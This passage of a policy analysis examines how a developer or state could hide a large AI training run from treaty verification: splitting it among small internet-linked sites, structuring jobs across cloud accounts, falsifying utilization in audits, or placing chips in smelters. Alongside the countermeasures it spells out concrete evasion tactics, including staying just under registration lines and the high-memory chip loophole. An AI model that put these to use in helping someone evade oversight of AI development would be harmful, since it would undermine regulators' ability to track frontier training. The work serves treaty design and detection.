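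This forecast is about networks that must recruit their participants. A company or state that already owned 30,000 chips could use the same methods without recruiting anyone, and it could install faster connections than volunteers have. Its main technical concern would be how much computation it lost by dividing the chips among many sites. For models of more than a billion weights, researchers have measured that loss only up to 16 replicas.

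## How far many small sites lower the detection threshold

With low-communication methods, a developer could in principle divide a large run among sites of 16 chips. Each site would draw about 24 kW, roughly 1/400 of the power of the smallest data center that satellite images reliably reveal. Rahman simulated such runs in May 2026 and concluded that they could exceed every training threshold that governments have enacted or researchers have proposed. The simulation supports that conclusion, but it gives much less support to the paper's claim that the resulting models would match today's frontier models, because splitting a run this finely wastes most of the computation.

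### The scenario

Rahman imagines a well-funded developer trying to evade MIRI's proposed treaty, the strictest scheme he found. The developer keeps every site at or just below the treaty's registration line of 16 H100-equivalents. The sites exchange updates over internet connections of 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s) with a delay of 100 milliseconds, and the developer has 740 days. The authorities search for signs of the run in internet traffic, electricity and water use, and satellite and thermal images, and inspect places they suspect.

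The simulation covers only pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Rahman chose it because it requires the most communication, and he expects fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to be easier to spread across sites.

The treaty's drafters had already tried to prevent this kind of evasion. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) quotes their definition, which treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connection between them exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work together. The third condition makes a distributed run illegal at any connection speed. The drafters chose 25 gigabits because almost no buildings other than data centers have connections that fast, and because developers considered slower connections impractical for training. Rahman's sites need only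 1/250 of that speed. If an inspector found one of them, its owner could deny that it was working with others.

### How much of the training survives

The simulator starts with the operations that all the chips perform and reduces them in two stages:

C_local = operations performed × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

C_local is the amount of computation that would have achieved the same result in a single cluster. C_quality also allows for a model that is too small for the amount of training it receives. The efficiency η is itself a product:

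η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The factor η_H is the fraction of computation that remains useful when sites train alone for H steps between exchanges. Rahman models it as 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion weights, α is about 0.05, so η_H is 91% at 50 local steps.

Compressing the updates costs very little in the simulation. Rahman sets η_comp at 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on Covenant-72B.

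The largest loss in most of the simulated runs comes from η_rep, which ranges from 0.90 to 0.15. It reflects drift between copies of the model, which increases with the number of copies and decreases with model size. Rahman compares two copies to hikers descending parallel valleys, whose average position may be on the hill between them.

The last factor, η_act, matters only when a model is too large for one site and is split across several. These sites then have to send each other activations, the intermediate results that pass from one layer of the model to the next. Compressing activations to send them over the internet makes them less accurate.

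The penalty χ comes from a 2022 study known as Chinchilla, which found that each amount of computation has a best combination of model size and amount of training text. A 16-chip site has little memory, so its model must be small. The developer can use more computation only by training that small model on more text, which improves performance less than using the same computation to train a larger model. In Rahman's results, the best ratio is about 25 tokens per weight.

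### Sites and costs

The table shows the cheapest arrangement the simulator found for each target. Costs include chips, servers and networking, but not electricity, buildings or staff. Dividing C_local by η gives the operations performed.

| Target for C_local (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Operations performed | η | C_quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (MIRI's ban) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 |
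| 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | $6.3 million | 5.7 × 10^24 | 60% | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 8.1 × 10^25 | 26% | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 2.5 × 10^26 | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5) | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.6 × 10^26 | 42% | 1.9 × 10^25 |
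| 10^26 (California threshold) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 |

At the EU threshold, training across dispersed sites costs about three times as much as training on a single cluster. With 1 Gbit/s connections, 16 sites and $13 million would be enough, while 10 Mbit/s connections would raise the cost to $2.8 billion. Rahman still rejects limits on internet speed as a countermeasure, because they would have to be far below the speeds households already have. The 100-millisecond delay has no significant effect, since each exchange of updates takes far longer.

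Rahman also thinks that monitoring internet traffic would achieve very little, because a site needs less than 40 Mbit/s, which an average American household connection can handle.

The $3.8 billion figure is too reassuring for a regulator, because the European and Californian laws count the operations used in training, not the number an efficient cluster would have needed. By that count, the $441 million run in the table is at two and a half times California's threshold. One 16-chip site can perform about 8 × 10^23 operations in 740 days, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, so about 125 sites could cross California's threshold with roughly $110 million of hardware. A single site would fall just short of the threshold in MIRI's ban.

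The time limit affects these results more than Rahman suggests when he writes that the configurations would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins even in six months. The simulator selected each configuration because it barely reaches its target in 740 days, so in six months it would do only a quarter of the work. A developer with only six months would need at least four times as many sites, and more where extra copies of the model reduce efficiency.

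### How good the models would be

The paper's own figures don't support its claim, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats in similar words, that dispersed training could produce models "as capable as current frontier models". The largest run in the table uses 4,706 sites and is equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of efficient central training, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. That is about a third of the estimate for GPT-5 and about 4% of the estimate for Grok 4, and the largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger than either.

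Returns also diminish quickly. Going from 34 sites to 4,706 costs over 120 times as much but yields only 3.3 times as much useful training, mainly because the model is too small. In the largest run, a model with 180 billion weights gets 51 times as much training as is ideal for its size.

Rahman considers C_quality too pessimistic when overtraining is moderate. Companies often overtrain on purpose, because a small model is cheaper to run for years afterwards. That is a reasonable argument for the runs at the top of the table, where the excess is 30% or 40%, but not for a 51-fold excess.

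A better defense is that training methods have improved since 2023. If software efficiency triples each year, as Rahman assumes, 2 × 10^25 FLOP spent with 2026 methods would produce a much better model than GPT-4. Legitimate developers have the same methods and far more computation, so better methods narrow a hidden run's gap with them only if a treaty restricts what they can train. MIRI's treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, so a developer using 2 × 10^25 would be well ahead of anyone who complied.

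Data may be a harder limit. Rahman assumes that the developer has enough good text to avoid repeating any, and puts the need at "tens of trillions of unique tokens" for the largest runs. At six operations per weight per token, the 4,706-site run would process about 235 trillion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3. A model learns less each time text is repeated, and the simulator does not account for this, so the true value of the run is probably below 2.1 × 10^25.

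The efficiency estimates are extrapolations too. Rahman fitted the main factors to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights, then applied them to networks with up to 250 times as many copies. For a network of 2,000 sites that splits the model eight ways, conservative assumptions about compressing activations cut C_quality by 49%. The Chinchilla formula also comes from smaller runs of at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and Rahman acknowledges that it could be wrong in either direction.

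However, Rahman's penalty for adding sites is harsher than Epoch AI's. His 625 sites need six to seven times as much computation as one cluster, a penalty that Epoch AI's extrapolation reaches only at about 10,000 sites.

Rahman thinks Covenant-72B's scores confirm the simulator at a scale of 72 billion weights, although better training data may explain much of that result. He originally assumed 16-fold compression and raised that to 150-fold after the Covenant-72B results came out.

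### Idle chips in the two largest runs

The two largest runs use surprisingly little of their hardware's capacity. The most a run could compute is its number of chips multiplied by their peak rate and by 740 days. The operations performed are about 40% of that maximum in the first five rows of the table and about 2.7% in the last two.

The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it's probably because the chips spend time waiting for data. In the last two rows, pairs of sites share one model, and each site has to send activations to its partner over the internet at every training step. Rahman's results for other connection speeds fit this explanation. When he reduces the connection to 10 Mbit/s, the simulator again splits the model between pairs of sites, and the chips achieve only about 0.4% of their peak performance.

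The 4,706 sites contain 75,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, about 2,000 H100s in one cluster could perform 10^26 operations in the same time. Around 400 H100s could perform 2.1 × 10^25 operations, the dispersed run's effective compute after both penalties.

The number of chips also determines how much maintenance the network needs. Meta's rate for Llama 3.1-405B was one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 4,706 sites would have about 36 failures a day spread across them, and any technician who made a repair could blow the whistle. A network of 34 sites would have about two failures a week, which a very small team could handle.

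### What a 16-chip site looks like

At 1,500 W per chip, 16 H100s draw 24 kW, about as much as 20 average American homes. Even a site four times that size can be cooled with packaged air conditioners like those on 43% of American commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten add that its electricity use is similar to that of each of millions of mid-size businesses.

However, outside observation has already missed much larger sites. A single cluster of about 200 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in 740 days while drawing 0.3 MW, less than any of the four data centers that Joshua Clymer's satellite classifier missed. A developer worried only about satellites would put the whole run in one building and avoid the drawbacks of splitting it. Using 16-chip sites makes sense only if someone is enforcing a registration rule by means that don't depend on seeing the building, such as chip records, insiders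 or inspections.

Larger sites are a more serious problem for outside observers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a run on 100,000 H100s, split among 20 data centers of 5,000 each. Each site would draw 7.5 MW, slightly too little for satellite images to reveal it reliably. In 100 days at 35% utilization, the 20 sites would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. On Epoch AI's trend, splitting a run 20 ways multiplies the computation needed by about 1.8, so this run would be equivalent to about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in one cluster. That is eight times the equivalent figure for Rahman's largest run, in about a seventh of the time.

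Such sites would need much faster connections than Rahman assumes, and a registry of large clusters would cover all of them. Scher and Thiergart warn that even small advances in distributed training could force a treaty's verifiers to monitor small clusters very invasively. Rahman's results confirm the warning for a threshold of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP. Near the frontier, verifiers could concentrate on sites of a few megawatts, because smaller ones waste too much.

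### The memory limit

Rahman's main proposal for fixing the treaty is to limit memory as well as computing power. AI chips keep the model in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The simulator needs about 14 bytes of HBM per weight, so 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total, can hold a model with about 91 billion weights.

Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100s have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but 4,000 gigabytes of memory. A site with these chips can train a model with about 250 billion weights without having to register, and drift and overtraining affect the larger model less. The 625 sites in the table use this loophole.

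The amendment would require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of HBM, even if its computing power is below the limit. According to Rahman, evaders would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run would rise by roughly 50%. MIRI, in a blog post published seven weeks before the paper, also gives a fivefold increase in sites but says the memory limit "nearly doubles" the cost. The blog post refers to "frontier-scale models" rather than 10^25 FLOP, which may explain the difference. MIRI also expects an evader to need tens of thousands of sites, whereas the largest network in the paper's main results has 4,706.

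The limit would not affect the smallest run in the table or the two largest, because each of their sites contains 16 H100s, whose combined memory of exactly 1,280 gigabytes is still exempt. The cheapest violation of MIRI's ban would still require two sites and cost $1.6 million.

Faster connections also make the limit less effective. At 300 Mbit/s, the cheapest way to reach 10^25 FLOP already uses sites of 16 H100s, although the resulting model is weaker than the one in the table. The amendment therefore mainly hinders medium-sized runs over slow connections.

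Rahman expects the amendment to burden few legitimate users, since servers with eight H100s have only 640 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight Blackwell chips would exceed the memory limit, with 1,536 gigabytes at the 192 per chip that Rahman lists for the GB200. But it would also exceed the existing limit on computing power, so its owner would have to register even without the amendment.

### Whether dispersal defeats compute thresholds

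Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 newsletter article, made this argument before Rahman's simulation. It objected to American proposals that would have made data centers verify the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a large model. The article argued that with any such threshold, evaders would know exactly how small to make each piece of a divided run. At the time, it was unclear whether developers could combine data centers with different owners or different kinds of chips. Covenant-72B has since been trained on hardware from many owners, and Google's Decoupled DiLoCo experiments have mixed two generations of chips, though both were far below frontier scale.

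In the main reply, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier training, even with all their sites combined, so a government could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of computing power and could share that information. Heim and Pilz also expected each site to be too large to hide, or else to need conspicuous new fiber.

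Rahman's sites are too small to notice and use ordinary internet connections, so the points about buildings and cables don't apply to them. The point about chip ownership still applies to the largest run in the table. That run would need 75,000 H100s, and purchases on that scale would be hard to miss. But a run at the EU threshold would need only 544 chips, fewer than 1 in 25,000 of those in the world, and tracking the dozen largest buyers would not reveal a purchase that small.

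Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks will gather enough chips this decade, and expects the largest companies to avoid internet training because they can afford more efficient data centers. Both judgments assume large data centers remain legal. If a treaty banned large runs, a company or state that already owned the chips would have a reason to scatter them. Epoch AI concludes that internet training sets a minimum size for the models regulators can hope to control by watching large data centers.

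*Distributed and Decentralised Training* argues that the new methods change where developers can use their chips but don't reduce the number they need, so export controls on chips remain useful. Rahman finds that dispersal increases the number needed, about threefold at 10^25 FLOP and nearly 40-fold at 10^26, which strengthens the case for such controls. A registry that covered most of the world's chips would catch a dispersed run more easily than a centralized one of the same value. But Rahman doesn't rate any countermeasure, including a registry, as highly effective against a state.

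*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, treats dispersal as one of several developments that reinforce each other. Barnett thinks the memory limit might be enough. If it isn't, governments could lower the size at which clusters must register, but tracking would become more difficult and intrusive. MIRI's current threshold already corresponds to about seven Blackwell chips, so a much lower one would mean registering individual servers and perhaps single chips.

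Better training methods also reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. At even the slowest rate, a run of about 7 × 10^24 FLOP next year would match one of 2 × 10^25 FLOP this year. In Rahman's simulation, the smaller run needs about 100 sites instead of 4,706.

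## Training inside cloud capacity that already exists

A developer could hide a training run inside a publicly known data center instead of building a secret one. A customer might rent the chips and spread the work over several accounts or cloud providers, so that nobody sees the whole run. Or the data center's operator, perhaps on its government's orders, might declare the site and use part of it for undeclared work.

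Outside observation adds little in either case, because the site's declared business already explains its power use and heat output. The useful evidence is in the provider's records or inside the building.

### How a customer could split a run

Compute structuring means dividing a workload among accounts, providers or clusters so that each part stays under a reporting limit. The term comes from finance, where people break up large transactions to stay below the amount that banks must report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider three forms:

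- **Sequential:** the developer trains for a while on one account, then continues from the partly trained weights on another.
- **Disaggregated:** several accounts train copies of the model at the same time and exchange updates, as in DiLoCo.
- **Masked:** the developer makes training look like other work, such as serving a model or simulating the weather.

Seferis and Fist think the sequential form, which uses one provider after another, is the easiest and cheapest because the training itself hardly changes. It also avoids the losses of training many separate copies of a model. But each provider must supply a large cluster in turn. Finishing 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take 33,000 H100s at a time, and few customers rent that many.

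### What a provider can detect without reading customer data

The detection method builds on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that cloud providers keep records for regulators and help verify compliance. Providers know which hardware a customer has reserved and for how long. For maintenance, they also measure energy use, traffic between servers, and data entering and leaving the data center. Some record how busy each chip and its memory are. Providers don't collect the customer's code, training data or training settings.

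Seferis and Fist propose that the provider compare each job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers. The provider would classify a job above all three thresholds as training, and a job above one or two as "potentially training". If the legal limit is 10^26 operations, they suggest setting the total-operations threshold at 10^24 to catch pieces of a larger run.

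The provider then adds up the computation in each customer's suspicious jobs, counting those that ran in sequence and those that ran in parallel if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. It flags the customer for inspection if the sum exceeds the legal limit, or if the combined speed could train a frontier model in less than three or four years. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that speed is about 10^18 FLOP/s, the peak rate of roughly 1,000 H100s.

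Seferis and Fist ran no experiments and report no error rates. They defend the method by arguing that masking can add fake activity to a job but can't reduce the computation that training needs. They also argue that splitting a run into a sequence of jobs doesn't help, because the provider adds the parts together, and that parallel jobs must exchange updates, which the provider can measure.

The argument that network traffic would expose a training run split into parallel jobs has weakened. Seferis and Fist considered experiments that cut communication about 500-fold, and argued that even a 1,000-fold cut would leave conspicuous traffic at frontier scale. They concede that detection by traffic fails if the parts need to exchange almost nothing. Covenant-72B has since cut uploads by a factor of at least 2,200, so a data threshold set 1,000 times below ordinary training traffic would have missed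 it. An analyst could still look for regular exchanges, since a training job on a single cluster has little reason to communicate with the outside. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* argues that this pattern may be unreliable because developers can vary the time between exchanges.

The method would also flag many innocent customers. About 116 H100s running at full speed perform 10^24 operations in 100 days, and the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have run more than 400,000 jobs of that size in a year. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms to avoid missing a dangerous run, and expect few inspections because few companies can afford frontier training. The speed test shortens the list. With 15 million H100-equivalents in the world, at most 15,000 customers could each be using 1,000 at once, and the real number must be much smaller.

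### Measured error rates

The best published measurements of whether a provider can recognize training are in Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They took nine readings a second from counters built into Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use, and trained a classifier to separate training from other work. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models. They also designed 20 families of disguises and tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others.

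| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy over all recordings | 98.2% |
| Share of training recognized | 98.9% |
| Share of other work wrongly flagged as training | 3.06% |
| Accuracy on unfamiliar disguises, excluding those designed with knowledge of the classifier | 95.2% on average |
| Detection of disguised training on several chips at once | At least 99.6% |
| Detection of unfamiliar disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | 43–87% |

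Rahman and Tajdari attribute much of this success to energy use. Computing the gradient takes about twice as much work as running the model forward, so training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference. A developer can slow training down or mix it with other work, but then needs more chip time.

These rates may not carry over to a frontier run, because the experiments used at most eight chips at a time and lasted about three minutes on average. Nobody has published similar tests on thousands of chips over several months.

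Most training in a commercial cloud is legal, so a provider that recognizes training still has to establish how much computation went into one model. Part of that computation may have happened elsewhere.

### Why providers would need to share information

If a developer split a run of 10^26 FLOP equally among ten providers, each would see 10^25 FLOP. Many AI companies could have legitimate reasons to run a job that large. Seferis and Fist therefore assume that providers verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using identifiers in place of names. They acknowledge that providers only partly do this today, and that the main obstacle is getting governments in different regions to cooperate.

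They also assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. This is reasonable for a whole run, but far more companies could host one piece of a divided run. If small providers stay out of the reporting system, the central body will underestimate the total.

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends monitoring use below the reporting threshold, partly to reveal structuring (splitting a job to stay under the threshold). Small enough pieces could still escape notice, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would need more than 100 of them to keep each one under Seferis and Fist's 10^24 screen. In Rahman's simulation, a network of about 100 sites wasted roughly three-quarters of its computation. If the legal limit were lower, the screen would have to be lower too, which would mean many more reports.

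The value of sharing customer records between providers depends on who organizes the run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* separates distributed training, in which one organization coordinates chips in several places, from decentralized training, in which a community contributes chips without a central body in charge. A company that rents from ten clouds is doing distributed training, and because it pays all the bills, shared records could identify it if providers check who owns each customer. In a decentralized run, the customers may be separate people, and the records would correctly show many small users. An investigator would have to find the project that connects them, which may be easy if it recruits in public. The paper concludes that identity checks and workload monitoring are not advancing fast enough to address the risk of structuring.

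### Customer-identification rules in force

The United States does not appear to have a general rule requiring cloud providers to identify their customers. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers, but AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* still lists it as a proposal.

The requirements now in force come from export controls. Since 15 January 2026, companies applying to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China or Macau have qualified for a more lenient review only if they show that the recipient screens its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. They must also list remote users connected to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran (Federal Register, 2026).

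A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, was responding to Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips but appeared free to rent them in Southeast Asia, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that gives companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s, citing TechCrunch. The limit applies to one data center or to several "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access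 to Advanced Computing* (2026). In effect, this is meant to keep companies from avoiding the limit by splitting their computing across sites. BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of how foreign data centers check their customers and who owns those customers.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote access used to train models for the restricted companies. Data centers already over the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

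The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, and had supported a bill to give itself the authority to control it. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, as Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers* reports.

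Even if the rule survives, it will be only a partial defense against covert training. It targets customers from particular countries, so it does nothing about an American company hiding a run from its own government. A customer could also use 750 H100s without a license, and at 35% utilization these could perform 8 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, eight times the level at which MIRI's treaty would ban training. And if a customer linked data centers with different owners, the operators might not know about the connection.

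### When the operator is the one hiding the run

Customer records are much less useful if the operator is hiding the run, because the operator keeps them. The operator could also falsify readings from the chips. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that their classifier would work against such an operator only if the hardware protected the counters from tampering, signed the readings, and verified the monitoring software.

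An inspector can instead use compute accounting, which compares the chip-hours a site had available with the chip-hours that its declared work explains:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − hours idle or under repair − hours needed for declared work

Inspectors can count the chips or take the number from a registry. Power meters show whether chips that the operator reports as idle were running. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those disclosures would help inspectors estimate how many chip-hours were available, but not what the chips were used for.

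Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check the work by rerunning parts of it on a small cluster that both sides trust. Power meters and other sensors outside the chips would help estimate whether the declared jobs account for all the computing at the site. Inspectors could add this equipment to existing data centers without having to trust the AI chips, but they would need tamper-proof enclosures, suitable sensors and a reliable way to estimate the highest utilization a given job could achieve.

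### Would an audit notice 10^26 FLOP?

Suppose a declared site has 100,000 H100s and its operator secretly diverts some of them for a year. At 35% utilization, one H100 performs about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 9,200 chips, or 9.2% of the site. They would draw about 14 MW, so a power meter would expose an operator who claimed they were switched off, but not one who claimed they were running a declared job.

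Whether the accounts reveal the diversion depends on their accuracy. The table assumes normally distributed errors in the auditor's estimate of the unexplained share, with a 95% margin of 2, 5 or 10 percentage points. The auditor raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds the margin, which would happen 2.5% of the time at an honest site. Every row is for a site with 100,000 chips of the type named.

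| Diverted run, over one year | Chips diverted | Share of site | Chance of alarm, ±2 points | ±5 points | ±10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, H100s at 15% utilization | 21,400 | 21% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 99% |
| 10^26 FLOP, H100s at 35% | 9,200 | 9.2% | Over 99% | 95% | 43% |
| 10^26 FLOP, GB200 chips at 35% | 4,000 | 4.0% | 98% | 35% | 12% |
| 10^26 FLOP, GB200 chips at 35%, in 8-bit | 2,000 | 2.0% | 50% | 12% | 6% |
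| 10^25 FLOP, H100s at 35% | 920 | 0.9% | 14% | 5% | 4% |

An audit accurate to within 5 points would usually detect the run on H100s but probably miss it on newer chips. A run at the EU threshold would be almost impossible to detect at any of these margins.

The table is optimistic because it treats the errors as random. An operator could exaggerate how many chip-hours its legitimate work needed. If the declared jobs really ran at 35% utilization on 91% of the chips, reporting that they ran at 32% on all of them would account for all the diverted chip-hours. Both figures would look typical. The auditor would have to know what utilization each job could have achieved, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Repeating the audit would average out random errors but not this one.

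Frequent audits would still force the operator to train slowly. Finishing the same run in 100 days would take a third of the site's H100s, a discrepancy that monthly accounts would be much more likely to show.

A training run is easier to hide in a larger fleet. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A year-long run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy only 0.6% of those chips. An auditor checking totals could not reliably detect a discrepancy that small unless the margin of error were well under one percentage point.

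Random sampling might do better, because it doesn't depend on the totals. An inspector could choose chips at random and require the operator to show what each was computing. If 9.2% of the chips were diverted, a sample of 50 would miss them all less than 1% of the time. If 0.6% were diverted, a sample of about 500 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The inspector would need immediate access, so that the operator couldn't change the work first, and a trustworthy way to identify what each chip was computing.

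Sites that declare only inference are easier to check, since any training there is suspicious. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier would flag about 3% of the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s if all of them were running inference, and about 12% if 9,200 were secretly training. Even if it caught only 43% of the diverted chips, its worst result against disguised training, it would flag nearly 7% of the site's chips. A government negotiating a treaty might therefore want inference and training at separate sites.

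Research sites are the hardest to audit because declared and undeclared training look alike in sensor data. An auditor would have to account for thousands of experiments with no public results to check them against.

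## Compute at smelters, steel mills and former crypto mines

Nobody expects to find AI chips in a factory, which gives it one advantage over a cloud data center as a hiding place. A large plant also already has a grid connection of hundreds of megawatts, which takes developers longer to obtain than anything else they need. Since 2024, people who follow AI policy have repeated the idea that a state could replace a plant's machinery with chips without anyone abroad noticing. An openly announced conversion in Kentucky suggests that the grid connection would reveal almost nothing about the switch, but that nearly everything else about the plant would change.

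### The aluminum mill that became a steel mill

On a 2024 podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dylan Patel (no relation), who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, what China's leader would do if he became convinced that larger training runs were decisive. Dylan Patel thought China could build a gigawatt data center in about six months, and that outsiders would miss it among all the other factories under construction. He gave the example of an aluminum mill in China that he believed to be the world's largest, at more than 5 GW. He doubted that anyone could tell if its owners "stopped making aluminum there and instead started making AI there", because China could quickly open ten other mills to make up for the lost metal.

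Online retellings later changed the aluminum mill to a steel mill. Patel mentioned steel in another interview, with Lex Fridman (*Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*), but only to illustrate the size of Chinese industry compared with American data centers.

He was speculating aloud, and his figure of 5 GW looks too high. Epoch AI lists the 1.2 GW Maaden smelter in Saudi Arabia and the 1.6 GW smelter in Bahrain among the world's largest power users. Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a 5 GW smelter would produce more than 3 million tonnes a year, about 7% of China's output. A plant of 1 to 2 GW is a more realistic candidate and would still be large enough for almost any training run.

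### Why a smelter is better cover than a steel mill

A smelter continuously passes a strong direct current through molten material. If the current stops for more than a few hours, the metal freezes and ruins the equipment, so operators keep the load very steady. Data centers have similarly flat demand, and Koopmanschap and Barten say the same of crypto mines, paper mills and chip factories. They conclude that a utility would see a steady 10 MW load but could not tell from its size that it was powering AI.

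A training run fits this pattern well. According to Epoch AI, loads during training are fairly predictable, while inference and research workloads fluctuate far more. Hiding only the final run in a smelter would therefore change the shape of the site's demand less than moving a whole research program there. Cooling would leave a small trace in either case, because chillers work harder on hot days and a smelter's demand barely depends on the weather.

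Steel mills are worse cover than smelters. An electric arc furnace melts scrap in batches of about an hour, and it may draw 100 MW while melting and almost nothing while the crew empties and refills it. Replacing the furnace with chips would turn this uneven load into a steady one, and running chips beside a working furnace would raise the mill's minimum demand. A utility could spot either change in its meter readings, but a foreign analyst with only satellite images would see neither. Steelworks that make iron in blast furnaces get most of their energy from coal, so many of them have much less electricity to divert.

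### A small share of a large smelter

Patel imagined replacing the whole mill, but few runs need that much power. The table assumes H100s at 1,500 W each and a smelter that cuts metal production to keep its total power demand unchanged.

| Run | Power | Share of a 482 MW smelter | Share of a 1.6 GW smelter | Aluminum not made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP in 740 days | 7 MW | 1.5% | 0.4% | 8,600 tonnes |
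| 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 50 MW | 10% | 3% | 8,600 tonnes |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 250 MW | 52% | 16% | 43,000 tonnes |
| 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days | 1,250 MW | Too large | 78% | 214,000 tonnes |

A run of 10^26 FLOP would displace about 8,600 tonnes of aluminum, which China makes in two hours, so it would not show up in national production figures. The smelter might not lose any output, because modernizing its equipment to use 13 megawatt-hours per tonne instead of 14 would free 7% of its power, or more than 100 MW at a 1.6 GW plant. The largest run in the table would be much harder to explain, because most of the plant would have to stop.

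Traders do notice when a whole smelter closes. When Century Aluminum announced in June 2022 that it would idle its plant at Hawesville, Kentucky, traders quoted in Fastmarkets' *Century’s Hawesville smelter to close as energy soars, Aluminium prices slump* expected the premium that American buyers pay for the metal to rise. But that closure was public, and the United States has few smelters. Patel's argument that new mills could replace the lost output is plausible for China, although those mills would be large construction projects themselves.

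Electricity would be a minor expense. The finance chief of the aluminum company Alcoa said in an S&P Global report that smelters need power at $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour, and that data centers pay more than $100. Even at $100, electricity for the 50 MW run would cost only $12 million. Its 33,000 H100s would cost about $1.7 billion at the roughly $50,000 per chip used in Rahman's simulation. A smelter gives a secretive developer an existing grid connection and an innocent reason for using it, but doesn't help with the chips.

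### What changed at Hawesville

Hawesville is the best-documented case of an AI data center replacing heavy industry. According to Century Aluminum's *Hawesville to be redeveloped into high tech campus* (2026), the company sold the site in February 2026 to TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, and kept a minority stake. TeraWulf announced in July that Anthropic would lease the data center for 20 years. In August, TeraWulf filed an energy plan with the state of Kentucky that describes the old plant and the data center in some detail.

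| What changes | Smelter | Data center | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 482 MW | 482 MW, over the same lines | Nobody |
| Cooling | Heat leaves mostly through the buildings | Closed loop with large outdoor fans | Analysts with sharp satellite images |
| Water | 550,000 gallons (2.1 million liters) a day | No water for cooling, according to TeraWulf | Water authority |
| Backup power | Not described | Generators, which need an air permit | Satellite analysts, regulator |
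| Permanent staff | More than 600 | About 95, plus the tenant's | Neighbors, labor and tax offices |
| Raw materials and metal | Constant deliveries and shipments | None | Traders, freight companies, satellite analysts |
| Shape of demand | Flat | Nearly flat during training | Utility |

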